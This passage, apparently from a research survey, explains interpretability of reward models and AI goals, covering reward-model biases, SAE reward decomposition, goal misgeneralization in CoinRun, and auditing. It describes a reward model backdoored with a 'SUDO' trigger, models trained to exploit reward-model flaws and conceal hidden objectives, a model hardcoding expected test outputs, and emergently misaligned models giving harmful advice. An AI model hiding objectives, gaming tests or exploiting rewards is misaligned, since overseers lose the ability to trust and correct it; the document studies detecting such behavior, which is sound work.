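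Asking for the worst thing instead of the greatest did not reverse the token rankings. Many tokens scored badly on both questions, and a few, such as "depends", scored well on both. The reward evidently reflects both how well a word answers the question and how acceptable it is as an answer to any question.

They also compared the models with people, using a website where visitors had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and concepts. The models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.29 with the human ranking and 0.55 with one another. People ranked "Universe" first, but the models ranked it 320th on average. The models' disagreement with one another is stronger evidence of a problem than their disagreement with the site's visitors, because the visitors are not a representative sample and models that developers treat as interchangeable measures of human preference should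 agree more closely.

Some of the differences between reward models come from the language models they are built on, not from preference data. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared words about agency, such as "success", with words about communion, such as "family", on 54 versions of the question. Reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than those built on Gemma did, and communion words lower. The underlying language models showed the same pattern in their token probabilities before any reward training.

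To test this, they trained reward models from both starting points on the same data. With 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. It took about 100,000 pairs to largely remove it. Two models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 pairs still showed a gap, although their training method also preserves more of the original language model. A high score for "love" may therefore reflect the pretraining text as much as people's preferences.

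This kind of search finds the answers with extreme rewards but doesn't explain why they score that way. It is exhaustive only for one-token answers. When Christian and colleagues used gradients to search for longer ones, the best results were often ungrammatical strings with emojis. A language model might never write such strings during training, in which case their rewards wouldn't affect it.

### Dividing a reward among latents

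A reward model can also be built so that its score comes apart into readable pieces. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, call their design SARM; the paper appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026. They train a sparse autoencoder on activations from the middle layer of Llama 3, using only the last token of each sentence, and discard all the later layers. The reward is then a weighted sum of the latents' activations at the final token:

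$$r(x,y) = \sum_i w_i z_i.$$

Training on about 80,000 preference pairs sets the weights $w_i$ and adjusts the layers below the autoencoder. GPT-4o labels each latent based on the texts that activate it. A latent for calculations and programming and another for ethical considerations received positive weights, while latents for offensive language and for harmful advice received negative weights.

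The division is exact because SARM computes the score directly from the latents. SARM also scored higher on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, than a conventional model with more parameters (73.6 versus 71.8). When Zhang and colleagues replaced the autoencoder's encoder with a randomly initialized layer of the same size, the benchmark score fell to 68.4.

The latents' labels are less certain than the arithmetic. One of the texts used to label a latent "ethical considerations" is a routine offer to answer further questions, so that latent may partly reward courtesy. The layers below the autoencoder also keep changing during preference training, and nothing in that training restricts a latent to a single meaning.

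Explaining one reward at a time can also highlight latents that don't affect which response the model prefers. The final token comes after both the prompt and the response, so a latent can respond to the topic of the question. Suppose the calculation latent adds 0.4 to the rewards of both a correct and an incorrect solution to the same math problem. It may account for much of either reward, but it contributes nothing to the preference between them. A latent's contribution to a preference is $w_i\,[z_i(x,y_1) - z_i(x,y_2)]$, which is as easy to calculate with SARM as its contribution to a single reward.

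Zhang and colleagues also changed the weight of one latent that was more active in preferred answers to safety questions. The rewards of those answers rose, and other rewards barely changed. The reward is a weighted sum, so raising a latent's weight always raises the reward wherever that latent is active. The test therefore mainly confirms that the latent is active in those answers and much less active in others.

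### Latents that separate preferred from rejected answers

Li, Shi and colleagues' method, SAFER, works on an ordinary reward model and looks for latents whose activity differs between the two answers in a pair. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SAFER*, trained small Llama reward models on about 102,000 preference pairs concerning safety, and then an autoencoder with 16,384 latents. If $h_i^+$ is the total activation of latent $i$ over the preferred answers, $h_i^-$ its total over the rejected ones, and $C$ a constant that damps the scores of rarely active latents, the latent's score is

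$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C}.$$

GPT-4o rated the highest-scoring latents for their relevance to safety, and Li and colleagues kept 32 of them. They used these latents to rank the training pairs by how clearly the preferred answer was the safer one. To test the ranking, they reversed the labels of the top 5% of pairs and trained new reward models:

| Pairs reversed (1-billion-parameter model) | Safety score | Chat score |
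|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| Random 5% | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| 5% with the largest reward difference | 77.7 | 57.5 |
| 5% chosen by SAFER | 71.8 | 91.3 |

Reversing SAFER's pairs reduced safety the most and did not harm ordinary conversation. Removing the 4% of pairs at the bottom of the ranking raised a larger model's safety score from 94.9 to 96.5. The latents identify the data from which a reward model learns about safety.

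It is harder to learn about the reward itself from these latents. The top latent scores 0.59, so it is much more active in preferred answers, yet GPT-4o described it as capturing content that engages in or promotes harm. This may be because good refusals name the harm they refuse to assist with. The score measures a correlation, so, like the predictive directions in Guo and colleagues' experiments, a latent may separate the answers without influencing the reward. Longer answers also count for more because the totals are sums. If preferred answers had six sentences and rejected ones four, a latent equally active in every sentence would score up to 0.2.

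*Preference Instability in Reward Models* comes closer to a causal test by suppressing the latents that rise most when a change to the text flips a preference. In the poisoned model, this restored 95% of the preferences that "SUDO" had reversed on one dataset and kept 96% of the model's correct preferences on unaltered pairs. Suppression worked less well for paraphrases. In a reward model built on Qwen3-4B, it restored 44% of the flipped preferences but lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 83% to 60%, so the suppressed latents must also have contributed to correct preferences.

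| Approach | Target | What the reward models favored | Effect of $g(x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | Ranking of answers to one prompt | "Love" or "freedom", depending partly on the base model | None |
| SARM | A single reward | Technical content and courtesy or ethics, but not insults or harmful advice | Can change the credit, unless one subtracts a second answer |
| SAFER | Activity in preferred and rejected answers | Safe handling of harmful requests | None, since it doesn't use the score |

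The approaches could be combined. *SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) selects SAE directions that carry information about preferences and trains a small reward model using only the projections onto those directions. The model has less than 1% as many trainable parameters as most reward models.

### Tracing a reward through the network

Circuit research on reward models has barely begun. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, adapts the standard tools, which normally end at the logits of a vocabulary. A reward model has a single output direction $w_r$ instead, and its score splits into contributions from the layers just as a logit does:

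$$r = w_r \cdot h_{\text{embed}} + \sum_{\text{layers}} \big(w_r \cdot \text{attention output} + w_r \cdot \text{feed-forward output}\big) + b_r.$$

On about 695 preference pairs, the last feed-forward layer was almost always among the ten largest contributors to the reward in both of the models Nadaf studied. Nadaf also tried activation patching on six cases, three for each model, replacing each component's activations for the preferred response with those for the rejected one. The results were very different. The rank correlation between contribution and patching effect averaged −0.26 in one model and −0.03 in the other. In one case, the last feed-forward layer contributed 5.6 to the reward but had almost no effect when patched, while patching the first feed-forward layer changed the reward by 30.

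Nadaf attributes the gap to redundancy, since other components can compensate for a missing one. This is unconvincing for the last feed-forward layer, which has no later layers to compensate for it. Perhaps that layer adds nearly the same amount to both rewards, which would affect the scores but not the preference. The gap may also arise because the responses differ in length and wording, so patching may insert activations from unrelated tokens. The large effect of the first layer is less surprising, because replacing its output is close to replacing the words themselves. Six cases are too few to decide between these explanations.

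Nadaf also built directions for six concepts and added them to the activations. In the model Skywork, all six raised the reward by similar amounts, including the opposites "confidence" (0.77 per unit) and "hedging" (0.71). It would be odd for a model to reward both, so the directions may share a component that marks a good answer in general. Labels such as "rewards hedging" would therefore be premature.

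### Policy, value and outcome

In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as a language model that learns from rewards, observes a state $s$, chooses an action $a$ and collects rewards over time. Its policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in that state. Many agents also compute a value function $V(s)$, which predicts the total reward still to come. We can explain the policy to learn why the agent takes a particular action, or the value function to learn why it predicts a high total reward. Neither explanation directly accounts for the reward the agent goes on to collect.

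Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made separate maps for policy and value. They blurred one small patch of the screen at a time and measured

$$S_\pi = \tfrac12 \lVert \ell(s) - \ell(s') \rVert^2, \qquad S_V = \tfrac12 \big(V(s) - V(s')\big)^2,$$

where $s'$ is the blurred screen and $\ell$ the list of logits for the actions. As a check, they trained an agent on a version of Pong in which a few extra pixels encoded the move an expert would make. The policy map highlighted those pixels, whereas the map for a control agent highlighted the ball and paddles.

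The policy formula can also react to changes that have no effect on the policy. If blurring a patch raises four logits by 3 each, $S_\pi$ is 18, although the softmax probabilities remain the same. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2020) address this in *Explain Your Move*, which introduces a method called SARFA. It starts from $Q(s,a)$, the predicted future reward after each action, and applies softmax to these values. Let $\Delta p$ be the drop in the probability of the chosen action when a feature changes, and let $D$ be the KL divergence between the new and old probabilities of the other actions, rescaled to add up to 1. The score is

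$$S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}, \qquad K = \frac{1}{1 + D}.$$

SARFA gives a feature a high score if it supports the chosen action and does little to change the $Q$ values of the other actions relative to one another. A feature that raises all the $Q$ values equally scores zero, because it increases the agent's expected return without favoring the chosen action. The explanation of an action therefore excludes features that affect only expected return.

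In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) explained the value function of an agent that played CoinRun, a game with randomly generated levels and a coin at the end of each. They attributed the function's output to groups of hidden features and found some that responded to the coin, enemies and saws. When they edited the network so that it could no longer use the saw features, the agent ran into saws far more often, so these features affected its actions as well as its predictions.

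Beechey, Smith and Şimşek added the outcome as a target in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), and in 2025 they built a framework for explaining an agent's behavior, outcome and value predictions. To calculate a feature's Shapley value, one reveals features to the agent one at a time, records how much the target changes when that feature is revealed, and averages the change over every possible order. When the target is the outcome, one measures the reward the agent would collect if it had to act without the features that are still hidden.

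Suppose an agent must choose between two doors, and only one has a prize behind it. An arrow points to the door with the prize, and a lamp is on if the prize is 20 and off if it is 10. The agent always follows the arrow. It runs if it hears music and walks otherwise, which doesn't affect the prize. Each signal is equally likely to take either value. Now the arrow points left, the lamp is on and music is playing, so the agent runs through the left door and wins 20.

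| Target | With no signals | With all signals | Arrow | Lamp | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: probability of running left | 0.25 | 1 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.375 |
| Value: predicted prize | 15 | 20 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Outcome: average prize won | 10 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The music affects only what the agent does, and the lamp affects only what it predicts. An explanation of the agent's value prediction gives the arrow no credit, because the agent expects to find the prize whichever way the arrow points. But without seeing the arrow, the agent would choose the wrong door half the time. Someone who used this explanation to account for the agent's success would credit the lamp instead of the arrow.

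### Testing what a map suggests

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2020), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, objected that researchers often read causal stories into saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that affect a target, without testing them. In Breakout, a player clears bricks with a ball and can open a tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it. Saliency maps sometimes highlight this tunnel, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim for tunnels. Atrey and colleagues tested this by moving the pattern of bricks sideways in an editable version of the game. If the agent recognized tunnels wherever they appeared, the highlighting should have moved with the tunnel, but it depended heavily on the tunnel's position.

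A map made by blurring contains causal information, since the blur changed the output. But it can't establish that the network treats those pixels as a tunnel, or that it has a plan involving one. Both claims predict how the agent would behave in other situations, so researchers can check them by creating those situations. Michaud and colleagues combined maps with altered examples to study reward functions learned in grid worlds and Atari games. *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (Marks, Abdullah and colleagues, 2024) reports that Michaud and colleagues found these functions often relied on incidental features of the environment.

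### From a reward to a trained model

Even a perfect explanation of a reward model would not tell us what the language model trained on it will do. Training usually rewards high scores but penalizes departures from the original model, the base model. The ideal result of this compromise is

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_x}\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)},$$

where $\beta$ sets how much the reward counts and $Z_x$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Adding $g(x)$ to the reward multiplies every term by $e^{\beta g(x)}$, which $Z_x$ absorbs, so the trained model doesn't change either.

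The base model can easily outweigh the reward. Suppose it gives one answer a probability of 98% and another 2%, and the second answer's reward is higher by 2. With $\beta = 1$, training multiplies the odds of the second answer by $e^2$, or about 7.4, which raises its probability to only 13%. The trained model still gives the lower-scoring answer 87% of the time. For any two answers,

$$\log\frac{\pi_r(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_r(y_2 \mid x)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_2 \mid x)} + \beta\,\big[r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big].$$

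The contrast between two answers in the trained model therefore equals their contrast in the base model plus a multiple of their reward difference. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients attributions would split into the same two parts, so an explanation of the reward difference leaves out the base model's part.

The formula can also be used in reverse, to find a reward that would produce one language model from another. Such a reward exists for almost any two models. It is a multiple of the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, plus an arbitrary function of the prompt. Christian and colleagues calculated such a reward for turning a Gemma model into a Llama model, giving more weight to tokens that at least one of the models was likely to produce. For the question about the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" had the highest reward and "Love" nearly the lowest. Nobody had trained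 the Llama model from the Gemma model with a reward for freedom, so the fact that a reward can describe a model's behavior is not evidence that the model pursues it.

Real training also falls short of the ideal result. A model learns only from the responses it tries, and it may learn a goal that merely coincided with high rewards during training. Training can also have side effects. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes an experiment by Beigi and colleagues in which a model that learned to exploit a reward model's bias toward flattery also wrote longer responses, and vice versa. The two exploits lay in nearly the same region of the reward model's activations, so training aimed at one could easily reinforce both.

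Marks and colleagues tried to measure directly how much of the feedback a trained model had absorbed. In one task, the reward was the sum of published sentiment ratings for the words in a text, so the correct feedback for each word was known. They compared the model's activations for sentences such as "That movie was great" and "That movie was okay", treated the distance between them as the model's implicit feedback, and trained a probe to predict it. But this distance measures how differently the model represents two words, and the researchers supplied the sign that marks one as good and the other as bad. Subtracting the base model's contrast between two complete answers from the trained model's contrast between the same answers measures more directly what training changed. If the result doesn't match the reward difference times $\beta$, the model has learned something other than what the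 reward model scores.

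## What a target can show about a model's goals

If training has taught a model something other than what its reward model scores, researchers will want to know what the model now aims for. For testing, a goal is a disposition to bring about some result across varied situations. This definition doesn't require feelings or awareness. An agent whose goal is to reach a coin should reach it from the left or the right, go around obstacles, and change course when someone moves the coin.

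Researchers disagree about whether the word "goal" fits current models. Arghal, Chen and colleagues write in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) that nobody has established a reliable method for attributing goals to AI agents. Some of the critics they cite argue that behavioral tests become unreliable when a goal is vague or when several agents interact. Failure is also ambiguous, because an agent that misses a target may have the goal but lack the skill to reach it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore measures how fully a model uses its capabilities.

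*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) proposes a formal method for judging whether a system is goal-directed. It compares how probable a sequence of moves would be if the system were pursuing some reward, averaged over many possible rewards, with how probable it would be if the system were following some fixed rule. In a small grid world, a policy that reliably went to its target's former location received a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, while one that had memorized a single route and moved randomly elsewhere received 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so most studies rely on well-chosen test situations instead.

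### Why one output cannot settle the question

In CoinRun, the game that Hilton and colleagues used, the coin is normally at the right end of the level. An agent that collects it every time may be seeking the coin or the end of the level. Explaining one of its moves can't settle which:

1. A goal is a claim about what the agent would do in many situations, and one move comes from one situation.
2. When the coin is at the end of the level, both goals call for the same move, so the move is no evidence for either.
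3. An attribution adds information about what influenced the move. But an agent could use the coin as a landmark for finding the end, or the end wall as a landmark for finding the coin, so credit for the coin is compatible with both goals.
4. Explaining more moves from training doesn't help if the coin and the end coincide in every training level.

An invented example illustrates the last two steps. Let $c$ be 1 if the coin is to the agent's right and −1 if it is to the left, and define $e$ the same way for the end of the level. The target is the logit of "right" minus the logit of "left". In training, $c$ and $e$ are always 1.

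| Agent | Target | Credit for coin in training | Credit for end in training | Target when the agent has passed the coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2c + e$ | 2 | 1 | −1, turns back |
| B | $c + 2e$ | 1 | 2 | 1, keeps going |
| C | $2c + e + \tfrac12(1-c)^2$ | 2 | 1 | 1, keeps going |

Gradient times input gives agents A and C the same scores on every training level, yet the agents move in opposite directions once the coin is behind them. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero does show a difference, giving the coin 1.5 for agent C instead of 2. But it still gives the coin more credit than the end of the level, although agent C would run past the coin.

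### What the CoinRun agent had learned

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels with a coin at the right end, next to a wall, then tested it on levels with the coin in random places. The agent generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

Counting how often the agent collected the coin would have hidden this. In a later *CoinRun* replication by Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), such an agent still collected the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. But a policy that chose at random among three ways of moving right collected it in 55.50%, because the coin is often on the path. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the trained agent did slightly better only because it avoided monsters and lava. In one level, it kept jumping against the right wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

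"The end of the level" is also ambiguous, since the agent could be seeking the wall or simply moving right. Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through, and also examined the critic, the part of the agent that computes the value function:

| Test | Prediction if the goal is the coin | Prediction if it is the wall | Prediction if it is moving right | Result |
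|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin in a random place | Goes to the coin | Runs past | Runs past | Generally ran past |
| Wall the agent can pass through | – | Stops or returns | Continues | Continued in all 114 cases |
| Critic's value with and without a coin | Higher with | Same | Same | No discernible difference |
| Critic's value before and beyond the wall | – | Highest at the wall | Highest beyond it | Highest at the wall |

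The agent's policy and value function suggest different goals. Its actions fit "move right", but its value function was highest at the wall. Someone who explained only the value function would have predicted that the agent would stop there.

A gradient map of the critic's value highlighted the wall at least as much as the coin. Adding or removing the coin made no discernible difference to the average value at any stage of a level. This comparison is more direct evidence about whether the critic values the coin than the map, where any highlighting on the coin could suggest that it does.

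The agent's internal activations may not even represent the coin. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained helper policies to decide when to hand control to an expert. A helper given the screen image handed over control 11.4% of the time when a coin was present and never when it was absent. A helper given only the agent's late-layer activations did so 6.1% of the time with a coin and 13.4% without one, and its decisions seemed to depend on ledges instead. Trinh and colleagues infer that the activations don't represent the coin at all, but the helper may have failed to use a faint signal. A probe trained to detect the coin would have been a more direct test.

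Small changes to the training levels can separate the two goals. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of the levels made the agent much better at pursuing it. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent that trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of each level learned to find coins anywhere. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proposes testing whether the agent would change its behavior if someone guaranteed it the coin. An agent trained with the coin always at the end keeps running, so by this test it never intended to get the coin.

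A test can distinguish only between goals that would lead to different behavior in that test. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It usually chose the gem (89% of 102 cases), which suggests a preference for color over shape. A follow-up, *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), tested more combinations and found that an apparent preference for shape depended on which color channel of the image the agent used to detect its target.

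Arghal and colleagues applied similar tests to a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, which moved through a grid drawn in text. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached its destination. When there was no door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves went toward the key. This looks more like a weak attraction than a second goal, because the model still reached the destination in 98.9% of runs. The experiment also shows that single-token targets can hide a model's uncertainty. After the model had reasoned about its move, the probability of the chosen action was close to 1, so Arghal and colleagues instead counted how often it chose each action across repeated runs.

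### Auditing models with hidden objectives

In CoinRun the researchers had a short list of candidate goals, but someone who audits a language model may have none. Samuel Marks and colleagues set up such a case in 2025 by training a model to exploit flaws it had been told reward models have, and then to conceal this objective. Four teams that didn't know the objective investigated the model, and three found it. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts. The successful teams used SAE features along with other tools, including searches of the training data and manipulated prompts, so the result doesn't show how much the features contributed.

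Anthropic later reproduced this kind of model and reported that the model's objective carried over to new situations. It also found a feature related to exploiting reward models, but it didn't repeat the game with auditing teams, so it couldn't tell whether the feature would have helped them.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is an automated benchmark that makes such comparisons possible. It uses 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviors and not to confess it when asked. The auditor, another language model called Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the trained model and use one extra tool. It made ten guesses after each investigation and succeeded if any was right.

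The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which had a helper model write many varied openings for the audited model to continue as plain text. SAE features helped little overall, but they did help with one of the models that were skeptical of AI regulation only when discussing specific laws. For that model, the auditor reached the right answer in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with SAE features, because features about regulation and criticism of government prompted it to ask about AI policy. Two tools that only sampled text did better still, with 15 of 16.

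Finding a relevant feature was often easier than drawing the right conclusion from it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that just returned the expected test results. The SAE revealed a feature for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the auditor kept asking general questions about code and missed the behavior.

How a model acquired its behavior also mattered. Across tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents describing their behavior. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. Even the hardest models may be easier to audit than real cases, because narrow fine-tuning tends to leave readable traces.

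*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (November 2026) tested a newer method on seven AuditBench models, and it worked on all of them. These were the seven of 13 screened models that passed a preregistered test by showing their behavior on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it. The result therefore doesn't extend to behaviors that appear only rarely.

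Most behaviors in AuditBench are habits, such as flattering users or growing more cheerful as a conversation goes on. A secret preference for Russia's interests is closer to a goal, but an auditor would have to show that the model advances those interests in different ways as circumstances change before calling it a goal.

### Latents that rise and latents that fall

Instead of asking an auditor to guess, researchers can compare a model before and after training. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, did this with GPT-4o. They fine-tuned it on incorrect advice in areas such as health, law and car maintenance, which caused emergent misalignment. One version that had trained only on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. To find out what had changed inside the model, they:

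1. Ran both models on 44 prompts and measured how much the average activation of each of 2.1 million SAE latents had changed.
2. Kept the 1,000 latents that had risen most.
3. Steered the original model with each of these latents, had another model grade the answers for misalignment, and kept the ten that caused the most.
4. Read the texts that activate these ten latents to work out what they represent.

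Many of the ten represented characters or styles of speech, and the strongest was a "toxic persona". Adding its direction made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Its activation also distinguished misaligned models from aligned ones, sometimes before the graded answers showed a problem.

The second step discards any latent whose activation fell, however much it mattered. OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025), examined the 1,000 latents that had fallen most. Restoring some of them made the misaligned models behave well again. Many concerned giving advice or answering questions. The most effective latent had also fallen furthest, and it is most active at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Restoring it brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in every misaligned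 model tested.

Many of the best latents for restoring good behavior had little power to cause bad behavior when OpenAI subtracted them from the original model. A toy formula shows how this can happen. Suppose that misalignment is $\max(0, p - a)$, where $p$ is the strength of a toxic persona and $a$ that of the assistant persona:

| Model | $p$ | $a$ | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 2 | 0 |
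| Original, assistant persona removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Original, toxic persona added | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Fine-tuned, toxic persona removed | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned, assistant persona restored | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Removing the assistant persona from the original model has no effect because that model has no toxic persona to suppress. An explanation that ranks only the latents that rose would show what drives the fine-tuned model's bad behavior but miss what had suppressed it, which is shown by the latents that fell. It would describe the model as having gained a bad persona and leave out that it had also partly lost a good one.

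Neither kind of latent has to represent a goal. A persona affects what a model says in many situations, which satisfies part of the definition, but a model can sound malicious without working toward any result. For example, the "provocative" latent that Dupre la Tour and Mossing found may represent little more than heated language. To test whether a persona is connected to a goal, one would steer the model during a multi-step task and check whether it finds new ways to cause the same harm when the first way fails.

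### Two limits on what explanations can prove

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved the theorem that Arora and colleagues cited against methods such as Integrated Gradients, in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It applies to methods that are complete, as Integrated Gradients is, and linear. When a function is a sum of one-feature functions, a linear method gives each feature the credit it would get alone.

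Two models with a single input show the problem. Let the input be 1 and the baseline 0. The first model is $f(x) = x$. The second rises from 0 to 2 as $x$ goes from 0 to ½, then falls to 1 at $x = 1$. Both outputs change from 0 to 1 between the baseline and the input, so a complete method must give the input a credit of 1 in both models. But increasing the input slightly raises the first output and lowers the second.

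Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this can happen for any feature of any input if the class of possible models is rich enough, as it is for neural networks of reasonable size. Suppose someone has to decide from the credit alone which of two local behaviors a model has, such as rising or falling. Let the sensitivity be the worst-case probability of recognizing one behavior and the specificity that of recognizing the other. Then

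$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity},$$

which is no better than guessing. The theorem doesn't depend on what $f$ stands for, so replacing a logit with a contrast or a projection doesn't avoid it.

The theorem concerns the worst case, but attributions might be more reliable on real networks. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on eight standard datasets and tried to infer from attributions whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, performed close to chance in almost all cases. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did clearly better than chance on images.

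One approach is to fix the question first and then query the model repeatedly. This takes more work than producing a heatmap, but it answers that specific question. Suppose the question is whether a watermark of ten pixels affects an output that can't change faster than the pixels do. About 20,000 evaluations are enough to detect more than 90% of cases where changing the pixels by 5% changes the output by over 1%, with no false alarms. Moving the coin in CoinRun is the same kind of test, with the agent's path as the output.

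*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful to each model, stable across equally good models and complete all at once. The coin and the end of the level in CoinRun are an extreme case, because training gives a model no reason to rely on one rather than the other.

The second limit concerns explanations of the mechanism inside a network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute it from simpler operations:

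$$(a \text{ or } b) \text{ and not } (a \text{ and } b), \qquad (a \text{ and not } b) \text{ or } (b \text{ and not } a).$$

The network had two hidden layers of three units each, so Méloux and colleagues could test every possible circuit. They found 85 that reproduced its behavior perfectly, and each of these could be consistently read as a combination of logical operations in about 536 ways on average. They also took two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where each could be running. Both algorithms passed a strict test in which changing an intermediate value in the network had exactly the effect that the algorithm predicted.

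Intervening inside the network therefore doesn't guarantee a unique explanation. Larger networks had more explanations, and networks that had to learn several tasks at once had fewer, at least up to four tasks. Exhaustive tests like these are impossible on a language model. But Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, so the problem isn't confined to the smallest networks.

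One reply is that an explanation only has to predict and control what the model does, so having several explanations is harmless. Another is to require more of an explanation, such as accounting for the parts of the network it leaves out. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that how well an explanation fits a model is well defined. Even if it is, two explanations can fit equally well.

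The first reply is stronger than it may seem when the question is about goals. All 85 circuits compute XOR, so choosing a different one doesn't change the conclusion that the network computes XOR. Likewise, many accounts of an agent's internal computation may predict that the agent will run past the coin. If two accounts predict different behavior in some new situation, researchers can create that situation to test them. If their predictions never differ, choosing between them doesn't affect which goal the agent has under the definition used here.

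### Finding behaviors that nobody has named

Choosing the target first can be criticized as circular. If a researcher defines a target for malice, selects the latents that affect it and reports that the model contains latents for malice, they have found only what the definition allowed. They would miss a hidden loyalty to some company because nobody measured it.

The charge is only partly fair. Naming a behavior doesn't guarantee that any latent will control it, and steering can show that a candidate has no effect. Wang and colleagues also ranked the latents by how much their activations had risen, without using a label for misalignment. But a grader used that label in the third step to choose ten of the 1,000 candidates, and the 44 prompts had already determined which changes could appear. If the bad advice had also given the model a harmless new preference, the latent for it could have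 been among the 1,000 but not the final ten.

Some methods generate the candidate goals. Armstrong and colleagues let a CoinRun agent explore levels with the coin in new places, without any reward. Their algorithm, ACE, then generated two reward functions that fit the training data, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right end of the level. A person could look at a typical high-scoring image for each and choose between them. After that one choice, the agent collected the coin in 71.70% of test levels, compared with 59.13% for the standard agent. ACE is proprietary, which makes the result hard to build on. A language model would also have far more than two candidate goals.

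The AuditBench auditors didn't know what they were looking for, but their tools could steer them toward familiar problems. One tool, Petri, generates test conversations from a set of standard instructions, many of which concern high-stakes sabotage. Auditors who read Petri's summaries often tested for self-preservation, which auditors without the summaries almost never raised. Overall, auditors with Petri did slightly worse than those with chat alone (30.9% against 35.5%).

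Some of the models gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. Chat alone rarely revealed this, and none of the tools that looked inside the model helped. A tool that had the models write the user's side of a conversation with little direction worked better, because the models invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. This led the auditor to compare how the model treated people from different AI companies, and it found the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. Sheshadri and colleagues could count these successes because they had planted the behavior. If a goal had arisen by accident, an auditor would have no known answer to check its guess against, so it would have to make that guess a target and test it in new situations.
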